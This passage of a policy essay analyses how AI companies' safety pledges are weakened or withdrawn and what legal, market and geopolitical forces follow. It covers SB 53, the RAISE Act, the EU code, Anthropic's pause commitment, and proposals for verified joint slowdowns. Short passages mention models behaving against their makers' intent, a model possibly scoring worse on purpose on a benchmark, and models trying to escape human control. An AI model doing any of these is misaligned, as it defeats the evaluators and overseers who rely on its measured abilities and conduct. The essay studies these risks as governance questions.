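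The pretraining delay partly avoids this problem because Amodei said publicly that it would last at least six weeks, until January. That statement made the delay a pledge, though a very short one, and evaluators inside the company can notice if Anthropic breaks it. A competitor can reasonably take the January date into account when scheduling its own training. The release pause has no minimum length and no published standard for the filters, so it could end on any day that Anthropic decides its filters are good enough.

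## What it costs a company to withdraw a promise

A pledge constrains a company only if withdrawing it has consequences. The companies that dropped or loosened pledges between January 2024 and February 2026 suffered little measurable harm. Since January 2026, California has been able to fine large developers for breaking their own safety frameworks, but not for weakening them. Employees, customers and investors can penalize a company for withdrawing a pledge, but only if they notice, and the effects of their reactions are hard to separate from everything else happening to these companies.

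### What California can fine

California's SB 53 places its main duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. A developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification.

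That 30-day deadline seems to run from the change itself, so a company doesn't have to warn anyone in advance. It could start working under weaker rules on 1 March and explain why at the end of the month. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law does not define "material modification". The law also sets no standard for the justification, and no official has to accept it, so a company could probably just say that its competitors are ahead.

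Penalties depend on severity and can reach $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. The table shows how the rules apply to five situations.

| What the company does | Possible penalty under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Breaks a rule in its current framework | Up to $1 million |
| Weakens the rule, then publishes the new text and a reason within 30 days | None |
| Makes a material change to the rule and does not publish it | Up to $1 million |
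| Falsely states that it is following the rule | Up to $1 million, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith |
| Drops a ban on military customers from its usage policy | None, because SB 53 covers only catastrophic risk |

In 2024, Anthropic missed its three-month limit between safety tests by three days, then extended the limit to six months. If SB 53 had applied to that policy, Anthropic could have faced a fine for missing the limit but not for extending it, provided that it published the change and gave a reason.

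There is a sensible case for this design, since a state that fined companies for every loosened rule would lock in their early mistakes and discourage ambitious promises. But fining only breaches also makes precise promises riskier than vague ones. If a company repeated xAI's mistake today by releasing a model that exceeded a numerical limit in its framework, the Attorney General would have a fairly easy case. It would be harder to bring a case against a company that had promised to keep dishonesty "appropriately low".

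The fines are also tiny for the largest developers. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), or about $1 million every eight minutes. Lawmakers cut the maximum fine from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. A lawsuit by the state would probably hurt a company more through publicity than through the fine.

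SB 53 could not have penalised most of the withdrawals described so far, because five of the six main changes came before it took effect. The sixth, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, came later, and Anthropic published the new version and its reasons on the same day. Even if SB 53 had been in force earlier, it would not have protected the bans on military use, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

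### Why Anthropic keeps two documents

Anthropic had also kept its Responsible Scaling Policy separate from its Frontier Compliance Framework of December 2025, which it uses to comply with SB 53, so that changing the policy would not change the framework. Anthropic calls the older policy voluntary and says it reflects what best practices should be, even where they go beyond or differ from legal requirements.

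This separation has an advantage, because if every ambitious sentence in the voluntary policy could lead to a fine, Anthropic's lawyers would want to remove many of them. The compliance framework also covers some dangers for which the voluntary policy has no thresholds, including cyberattacks, nuclear and radiological weapons, and harmful manipulation. Gallagher's complaint that the framework is much thinner is about how much it demands, not the range of subjects it covers.

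The disadvantage is that Anthropic's best-known promises are in the document with less legal force. When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic wrote that developers would have to "be publicly accountable for the commitments made in their frameworks or face monetary penalties." Many readers would have assumed "frameworks" included the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic discussed in the same announcement.

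A court might not accept the separation. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the Responsible Scaling Policy seems to fit that definition. The Attorney General could argue that Anthropic has two frameworks and must comply with both. Anthropic could answer that the law refers to "a" framework and that the company has clearly identified which one it means.

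Even if Anthropic is right, SB 53 separately bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, and that includes statements about the voluntary policy. If Anthropic switched off its ASL-3 protections while telling the public that it was keeping them, the state could sue over the statement without proving that the policy was legally binding, but Anthropic wouldn't violate the ban by honestly announcing that it had changed its mind.

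### New York, the EU and consumer protection

New York's RAISE Act, which the state will enforce from January 2027, treats amendments in much the same way. A developer has 30 days to publish a material change and its justification, according to the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the maximum fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million before the state amended the law. Repeated breaches therefore cost more than in California, but a developer can still weaken the text without paying a fine.

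The European Union comes closer to regulating what a framework contains. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice spells out the AI Act's requirements for the most capable models. A company that signs the safety chapter must record how and why it changed its framework and give the EU's AI Office the unredacted new version within five business days. It must also keep the framework "at least state-of-the-art". European officials can therefore object to a weaker framework on a ground that Californian officials lack, although they would have to show that the new version falls short of good practice, not just that it is weaker than the old one.

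Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act applies either way, and fines for breaching it can reach 3% of a company's annual worldwide turnover. For Anthropic, 3% of third-quarter revenue alone would be about $500 million. A foreign government deciding how far to rely on a company's framework should therefore ask whether the company has signed the code, and whether the text the AI Office receives includes the promise that matters to that government.

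Under American consumer protection law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also act against companies that deceive their customers. In 2004 it settled a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the *Hooked on Phonics* reading programme. The company had promised not to share customers' personal information, then changed its privacy policy and applied the new terms to information it had already collected. In February 2024 the FTC warned AI companies that quietly rewriting their terms to allow new uses of customers' data could be unfair or deceptive.

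Both the case and the warning concern data that customers handed over under the old terms. The same reasoning would be harder to apply to a safety pledge. Someone who subscribed to Claude because of the pause commitment would have to show that the commitment mattered to the purchase and that Anthropic's wording was misleading, even though the policy openly said the company could amend it. A competitor that slowed its own research has an even weaker claim because it bought nothing.

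### What employees have been able to do

Google's employees changed the company's position more in 2018 than any law has since. After thousands of them protested against Project Maven and some resigned, Google let the contract expire and published a list of AI applications it would not pursue.

Later protests at Google have achieved less. In May 2024 nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts, as Time reported that August. Google deleted the list about nine months after the letter and signed its classified agreement with the Pentagon in 2026. Turner tried to change that agreement from inside the company and resigned after Google went ahead with it.

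Staff may have less influence than they did in 2018, but other things also changed. Google could give up Maven, a single contract, at fairly low cost in 2018, whereas by 2026 several competitors were selling AI to the Pentagon. The 2018 protesters could also demand that Google drop one named project, while employees who object to rewritten principles have no single decision to ask the company to reverse.

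The best-known resignation at OpenAI followed a promise that the company had not withdrawn. In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team studying how to control superhuman AI. Jan Leike, who helped lead the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. Losing a researcher of his standing hurt OpenAI, but he complained about the company's priorities in general, so nobody can say how much the broken promise contributed to his departure.

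SB 53 gives more protection to employees responsible for managing the most serious safety risks. A developer may not retaliate against them for reporting a violation to the Attorney General. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Anthropic has a similar channel for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. But an employee who thinks the board has made the policy too weak has no breach to report, and can only argue, resign or go to the press.

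### Customers and investors

Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment on 24 February 2026, and its sales kept growing fast. Mowshowitz puts third-quarter revenue growth at 45% over the previous quarter. That was slower than before, but he blames the slowdown mainly on customers' dislike of several models, limits related to data retention, and stronger competition from OpenAI, and does not mention the pause commitment.

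Those figures make a mass departure of customers very unlikely, but they cannot rule out a smaller effect. Anthropic withdrew its promise within days of the government's order to stop using Claude, and that order drove away some customers and may have attracted others who admired the company's stand. A business that cancelled its subscription in March may have been reacting to the withdrawal, the order, or something else.

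Share prices are even less informative. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares when they changed their pledges. Google's parent company, Alphabet, did, but it published its quarterly results on the same day that Google removed its list. Its shares fell by about 7% the next day, when investors were worried about slower growth in cloud computing and a large increase in spending, so any reaction to the change in the AI Principles would be impossible to isolate.

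The clearest reputational damage is among people who follow AI safety closely. GovAI reports that some of them lost trust in Anthropic's commitments because the company had let the pause commitment appear more binding than it was. The damage was partly temporary, as GovAI's own researchers began with a rather negative view of the new policy and became more positive as they studied it. They also noted that releasing a model without adequate safeguards under the old policy would have drawn heavy public scrutiny and perhaps new regulation. Under the new policy, Anthropic can publish a report admitting that the risk is too high and still release the model. GovAI doubts that this would provoke the same reaction, so the withdrawal reduced the backlash Anthropic can expect if it takes such risks in the future.

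### What Anthropic told its shareholders

Anthropic's share prospectus of October 2026 carries more legal weight than a policy page, and is worded more cautiously, because American investors can sue over materially false statements in a prospectus. Sharma (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that Anthropic says in the prospectus that it decides case by case whether to develop and release models, and that its assessments may lead it to delay a release, restrict access or withhold a model. Because Anthropic says only that it "may" do these things, an investor could not easily sue over a release that went ahead.

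Mowshowitz concluded from a close reading of the prospectus that Anthropic was playing down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make sacrifices for safety. He thought the company would bring in outside evaluators on its own but would slow its development only if the whole industry did. Five weeks later, Anthropic announced its six-week delay to pretraining without waiting for anyone else. An investor who relied on the prospectus would have expected less restraint than the company showed. This counts against treating legally risky statements as the best guide to conduct, although they may still be the best guide to what a company will guarantee.

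The prospectus also describes how keeping a promise can hurt a company. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports its warning that the dispute with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" however the court cases end. Customers might delay purchases, buy nothing or demand extra contractual protection. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advises investors to watch whether stronger safeguards slow releases, though it also calls safety central to Anthropic's brand. Shareholders therefore have reasons to want safety promises kept and reasons to want them dropped, but the sales lost during a pause are easier to measure than any loss of trust from failing to pause.

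Shareholders who wanted Anthropic to keep a promise would have few ways to force it to. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the founders have a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board. Sharma explains that outside shareholders can enforce the Trust's founding agreement only if they hold at least 10% of the voting power outside the Trust, excluding the founders' special share, have held it for a year, and keep it until the case ends. Since Anthropic raised $81 billion in the share sale alone, such a stake would cost more than $8 billion even if nobody else held voting shares. Even then, the agreement they could enforce governs the Trust, not the Responsible Scaling Policy.

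Sharma suggests that business customers negotiate their own protection, including notice when a supplier materially changes its safeguards, a right to have problems fixed and, where feasible, a way out of the contract. This is Schelling's "right to be sued" on a small scale. A few large customers with such clauses could make withdrawing a promise more expensive than a Californian fine would, but they would bargain over the safeguards that affect their own business, and a bank, for example, has little reason to use its bargaining power on a promise about biological weapons.

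### Who notices, and how quickly

People can't punish a company for changing a promise unless they know about the change. OpenAI's deletion of its ban on military use became public within two days because The Intercept was already watching that rule, and had asked OpenAI the year before whether it would enforce it. The Intercept added a further statement from OpenAI to its article on 16 January, six days after the deletion.

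More technical changes have taken longer to attract attention. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model. When the company released Claude Opus 4 that May, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the promise was missing. The table compares these cases with three others.

| Change | Who publicised it | How long after the change |
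|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deletes its ban on military use (January 2024) | The Intercept | 2 days |
| Google removes its list of forbidden applications (February 2025) | News agencies | Less than a day |
| Anthropic drops its promise to define ASL-4 tests in advance (March 2025) | Obsolete | More than 7 weeks |
| Google DeepMind removes numbers and named councils from its framework (September 2025) | Stelling and colleagues | About 3 months |
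| Anthropic withdraws its pause commitment (February 2026) | Anthropic | Same day |

Someone else may have spotted the two slower changes earlier without attracting much notice. The pattern still makes sense, because any reporter can understand a deleted ban on weapons, but it takes a specialist to see why a missing definition matters. The best example is probably Anthropic's competitor clause of October 2024, which was in a public document. GovAI found that many people still believed in 2026 that the pause commitment was binding. For most of that time, Anthropic had a reputation for a strict promise, although its actual promise left it more freedom.

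The chance of discovery also affects whether a company announces a change itself. Suppose, to use invented figures, that openly withdrawing a pledge would cost a company $6 million in lost goodwill, and getting caught in a quiet change would cost it $10 million. The quiet change is then cheaper on average whenever the chance of getting caught is below 60%. Trackers such as ConductAtlas and the Midas Project's Watchtower could therefore matter even if they rarely catch anyone, because companies that expect to be caught would find it cheaper to announce the change and give reasons.

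SB 53 should help in the same way, by requiring companies to publish material changes to their frameworks. It will do less to expose broken promises. Reports from protected employees are exempt from public records requests, and the annual summaries that the Attorney General must publish from 2027 will be anonymised. A competitor may therefore learn that someone reported a violation, but not which company the report was about.

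## How rival companies and foreign governments have responded

If competitors and foreign governments rely on AI companies' pledges, some will probably change course when a company withdraws one. A competitor that had been holding back might speed up or loosen its own rules, and a government might cite the withdrawal as a reason for a new policy. Their actions since January 2024 are hard to interpret because companies that loosened their rules usually had other reasons to do so, and governments seldom explain their military planning in public.

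### Whether other companies followed Google and Anthropic

Google's change of February 2025 cannot have prompted the other two well-known reversals on military use. OpenAI had deleted its ban almost 13 months earlier, and Meta had made its exception for American forces three months earlier, so if any company was imitating, it was Google. OpenAI loosened its position again in July 2026, but it attributed that to changes in AI capabilities, safeguards and threats, and it had already held a Pentagon contract for a year.

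Anthropic dealt with the same administration, customer and competitors, yet it kept its two limits on military use. Politics and competition may have made loosening such limits more likely, but they did not make it inevitable.

The table lists four later changes to frontier safety frameworks, with the earlier change that each one most resembles.

| Change | Earlier change it resembles | Reason the company gave |
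|---|---|---|
| OpenAI adds a competitor clause (April 2025) | Anthropic's clause of October 2024 | More capable models, more frequent releases, more developers |
| xAI turns several firm promises into "may" (August 2025) | None in particular | No log of reasons |
| Google DeepMind allows for the risk from competitors' models (September 2025) | OpenAI's clause of April 2025 | No log of reasons |
| OpenAI announces a rewrite of its Preparedness Framework (August 2026) | Anthropic's version 3.0 of February 2026 | Models approaching or reaching the critical thresholds |

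None of the companies cited another company's change as a reason for its own. They may still have imitated one another, since a company gains little by admitting that it lowered a standard because a competitor did.

A shared cause, such as the new administration in Washington, could explain why several companies loosened their frameworks at around the same time. It explains less convincingly why Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all adopted the same kind of clause, which lets a company take account of how dangerous its competitors' models already are. That similarity suggests that ideas spread between them. But any company that thinks its competitors are careless could easily have thought of the clause itself, and OpenAI's version was stricter than Anthropic's, with conditions that Anthropic's lacked.

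Companies outside the United States would provide a better test of whether American politics explains why American companies loosened their frameworks. G42, Naver and Cohere have frameworks too, and they work with the same technology under different governments. If they loosened theirs at the same time, American politics would be a poor explanation.

Many companies had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, which gave GovAI reason to worry that others would follow version 3.0 of its policy. Only a clause-by-clause comparison of the other eleven frameworks before and after February 2026 could settle whether they did. Even if OpenAI's rewrite turns out much looser, that would not prove that Anthropic's example caused it, since OpenAI announced the rewrite while it was struggling to apply its own rules to Astra.

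### Copying stricter rules

Companies also copy each other's restrictions. Eleven other companies published frameworks after Anthropic did, though several had promised governments at the Seoul summit that they would.

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei writes that when someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done so, he says, other companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". He has an obvious interest in believing this, and he doesn't identify the practice, calling it only "X". Still, his account is plausible, because AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers.

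If he is right, though, the other companies are not relying on Anthropic's promise. A company that copies a rule to attract recruits does not need to believe Anthropic will keep it, and can drop its own version once recruits stop asking about it.

GovAI points out that version 3.0 includes the same idea as a formal provision. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they are more effective and can match them at a similar cost. Two companies with this provision would tend to strengthen their safeguards in response to each other, whereas competitor clauses let them weaken their safeguards. But because the provision depends on strong evidence, secrecy limits it as much as it limits Anthropic's promises to delay.

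Anthropic's refusal to abandon its promised limits on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons may also have influenced what its competitor OpenAI said it would not do. When OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to supply the Pentagon's classified networks, two of its three red lines covered the same subjects. But OpenAI accepted looser contract language, so the Pentagon still had a leading model.

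### When one company slows down

When OpenAI slowed down over Astra in August 2026, Anthropic evidently did not treat its competitor's restraint as a reason to stop too. A week after OpenAI's first warning, Anthropic said that its own most capable models would not require a pause if the safeguards in a 186-page report were followed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic was answering a question about its own models, and it may have been right about them.

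By late September both companies had reported slowing their reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) links these slowdowns to a wave of incidents in which models behaved in ways their makers did not intend. Amodei had urged every company to act as if the Hugging Face breach had happened to it. If that link is right, each company slowed down in response to the incidents and did not need to trust the other to do so.

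Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay should be a clearer test of how rivals respond, because no such scare prompted it. A competitor could rely on Amodei's word and postpone its own training run, or take advantage of the delay by starting sooner. Outsiders may never learn which happened, since companies rarely announce when they start training.

### The calls for joint restraint

While companies were withdrawing promises to stop on their own, several of their leaders began asking for arrangements that would apply to everyone.

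| Date in 2026 | Who | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Anthropic | A globally coordinated mechanism for pausing AI development |
| By early July | Sam Altman of OpenAI | An international forum on advanced AI |
| Late July | More than 1,100 employees of AI companies | American support for an international framework that could slow AI development |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei of Anthropic | Evaluators inside every company, common limits among democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments |
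| 30 November | Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI | Shared capability thresholds, with proof of safeguards at each |

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes Anthropic as the first leading developer to call explicitly for such a mechanism. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI's Altman and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a similar appeal soon afterwards. Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also discussed common standards with world leaders at a G7 summit in France, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

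The petition came from employees at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. It said that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape its language, so it was partly a statement by OpenAI's management.

These proposals differ in how much they would stop. In June, Anthropic asked for a way to pause, not for a pause itself. Amodei wrote in November that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", and that he wanted to slow it down instead. Altman took a similar view in September. Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that Altman backed independent auditors and shared standards but said that pacing did not mean stopping innovation.

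The White House accord that six companies signed at the end of September was much more modest. The terms Mascellino (2026) lists in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* are all forms of oversight, and none limits how fast a company may proceed. Basu summed up the terms as companies pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing themselves. The companies' leaders had publicly endorsed slowing down together, but the accord did not require it.

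### OpenAI's shared thresholds

OpenAI's November proposal is the closest any company has come to describing a joint limit that others could measure. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes the proposal's two principles. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew.

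OpenAI suggests measuring progress by *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ to the *n* pieces of text that actually come next, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n).

A model that gives every correct piece a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ".

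This fits Schelling's advice to tie a bargain to something observable. Companies could disagree about whether a model "significantly helps" a weapons expert, but they should get the same perplexity if they run the same model on the same text. They would have to agree on the text, keep it out of the training data, and make sure nobody had adjusted a model to score worse than it could. Outsiders without access to an unreleased model could not check any of this.

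OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and perplexity does not measure that either. A perplexity score could show when a check is due, but somebody would still have to judge whether the model passed. According to Constantin, OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies followed the rules, or what would happen to a company that broke them. If each company decided for itself when safety methods had improved enough to loosen a limit, the arrangement would have the same weakness as today's frameworks.

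Altman and Brockman also write that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control, and that every leading developer should be willing to make the same commitment. But competitors could not tell whether OpenAI was keeping this commitment without a test for when humanity has lost control.

### What the demand for verification implies

A demand for verification is better evidence that a developer distrusts its competitors than a demand that everyone slow down together. A developer that believed its competitors' promises would have little reason to check them, but it might still want everyone to stop at the same time because it feared falling behind if it stopped alone.

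Developers could want a binding agreement in either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. Inspection alone could be enough in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma the agreement also needs a penalty for breaking it. OpenAI's proposal so far has neither an inspector nor a penalty.

Amodei's plan treats the two demands separately. Anthropic committed on its own to admit evaluators, which he calls the key step in making it possible to verify any commitment to slow down. He left common limits on the pace of progress to coordination between companies, and says some forms of it are legally difficult and need government support. This is probably because competition law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back products. Anthropic was offering evidence about its conduct before asking others to depend on it, which makes sense if it expected that its word alone would not persuade them.

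A leading AI developer can slow down alone for several weeks and remain among the leaders, so the claim that nobody can slow down alone is also too strong. OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and Anthropic began a six-week delay in November. Both companies remained among the leaders, but this is little evidence of whether a developer could do the same after a year's delay.

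A more cynical explanation for the calls is that a company that intends to race can safely support a joint slowdown if it expects others to refuse. President Trump had played down the idea in September, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". A public call for joint restraint is therefore weak evidence that a company would slow down, until the company does something it would rather avoid. Admitting evaluators who then publish an unflattering finding is much stronger evidence.

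In *Who Can Say No?*, McKee (2026) argues that companies need not wait for each other. He examined fifty older mechanisms for controlling decisions and found that almost all began as a single rule adopted by one party. This helps answer the claim that unilateral steps are pointless, but a collection of surviving mechanisms would tend to leave out first steps that nobody followed. McKee suggests that a company start by publishing who can stop a project and how long it takes to check a model compared with building one. This would be much less of a burden than a pause, so his suggestion avoids most of the problem.

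Verification may also be further off than the proposals assume. Cotra worries that people are discussing audits before there is much to audit, because companies do not make standardised safety claims that an outsider could clearly prove or disprove. An evaluator can confirm that a training run has not started, but confirming that a model will not try to escape human control is an unsolved scientific problem.

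### How China reacted

A day after Google removed its list, Junzhengping Studio, a commentary account set up by the Chinese army's newspaper, warned of "immeasurable risks to the world" and told Americans not to open Pandora's box. Geopolitechs' *Chinese Military* has a translation, and MLex's *China's military warns of risks following Google's AI policy shift* (2025) also reported the warning.

The commentary denounces the loss of Google's old promise, which implies that the promise was worth having. But it does not claim that China had held back any weapons programme because of Google's ban, or that China would now build more weapons. It calls for responsible use of AI and warns against an American pursuit of dominance. None of this shows that the author ever believed Google's promise.

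The antitrust investigation of Google that China opened that week does not appear to have been a response to Google's change. Geopolitechs dates the investigation to the day before the change, and Fortune (2025) lists it among the responses to Trump's new tariffs.

Two Chinese scholars responded to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in a China Daily interview, which appears in the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Anthropic and the Risks of AI Military Applications and Their Governance* (2026). Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University warned that the Pentagon's demands could fuel a global arms race. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said that punishing companies for keeping safety limits encourages the rest of the industry to put contracts first.

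Both scholars took Anthropic's refusal seriously, but neither suggested that China could depend on it. Jiang wanted agreement on red lines through the United Nations. Sun wanted safeguands that countries could verify, and said the main obstacles were a lack of common definitions and of basic political trust. He also doubted that traditional arms control would work well, because nobody can count AI systems the way they count missiles and because both companies and governments keep secrets. According to the same article, Anthropic kept its promise, but American forces reportedly still used Claude in operations against Venezuela and Iran.

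Chinese officials dismissed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The state-run Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook", as The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) reported.

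Beijing was reacting to the terms Amodei proposed, not to a broken pledge. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) explains that he had asked Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. He had also written that a coordinated slowdown could preserve the American lead. To Beijing, that looks like an offer of a joint slowdown that keeps China permanently behind, and even a perfectly reliable promise from Anthropic would not have made those terms attractive.

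None of these Chinese statements cites an American company's pledge, or its withdrawal, as a reason for Chinese policy. This is mild evidence that China did not rely on such pledges, especially since the army commentary would have been a natural place to argue that Google's decision forced China to respond. But a defence ministry that had planned around Google's ban would have good reason not to admit it publicly.

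### Governments that made pledges compulsory

Company frameworks have influenced policy more clearly in places that can regulate the companies. GovAI says they served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. The EU is the best example of a foreign government responding to these documents. It adopted the idea of a written framework and attached legal duties, which suggests it was not content to rely on voluntary promises.

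Laws also make imitation harder to detect. GovAI had hoped that other companies would adopt something like Anthropic's Risk Reports, but notes that much of their content resembles what SB 53 and the EU's code of practice already require. If another developer starts publishing similar reports, it may be obeying the law rather than following Anthropic.

The American government has also preferred orders to promises, even though it knows more about these companies than a foreign government could. By late July 2026 the Trump administration had spent two months restricting advanced models, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of one of its models. The administration was also considering whether to make the September accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super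 Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

The US and Chinese governments have also begun to deal with each other directly. In his November essay, Amodei welcomes White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Beijing would learn more about American intentions from a US government message than from a company's web page, though a hotline would not limit what either country builds.

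### What Chinese developers have promised

Axios reports that American companies and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would let China take the lead, where models that anyone can download are closing the gap.

Chinese companies have offered little written reassurance. None of the twelve frameworks METR counted belongs to a Chinese company. Zhipu AI, 01.AI and Minimax promised under the Seoul commitments to publish one, but METR's index lists none from them. Chinese developers also signed a separate set of industry commitments in December 2024, but signing a shared text does not replace a company's own danger thresholds and a rule for what happens when a model crosses them.

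No Chinese company appears among the retractions described so far, but this doesn't show that Chinese developers are more reliable than American ones, because a company can only retract something it has promised. Suppose, with invented figures, that every company has a 10% chance each year of withdrawing any given promise, independently of its other promises. A company with 30 checkable promises then has only a 4% chance of getting through a year without a withdrawal, while a company with one has a 90% chance, even though the two are equally reliable.

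A clean record is also weak evidence about a company that has made so few promises. If the company's chance of withdrawing its only promise within a year were 20% instead of 10%, it would still have an 80% chance of a clean year, so a competitor who saw no retraction could hardly tell the two cases apart. The three missing frameworks are more informative, because the companies promised something anyone could check and the deadline passed in February 2025.
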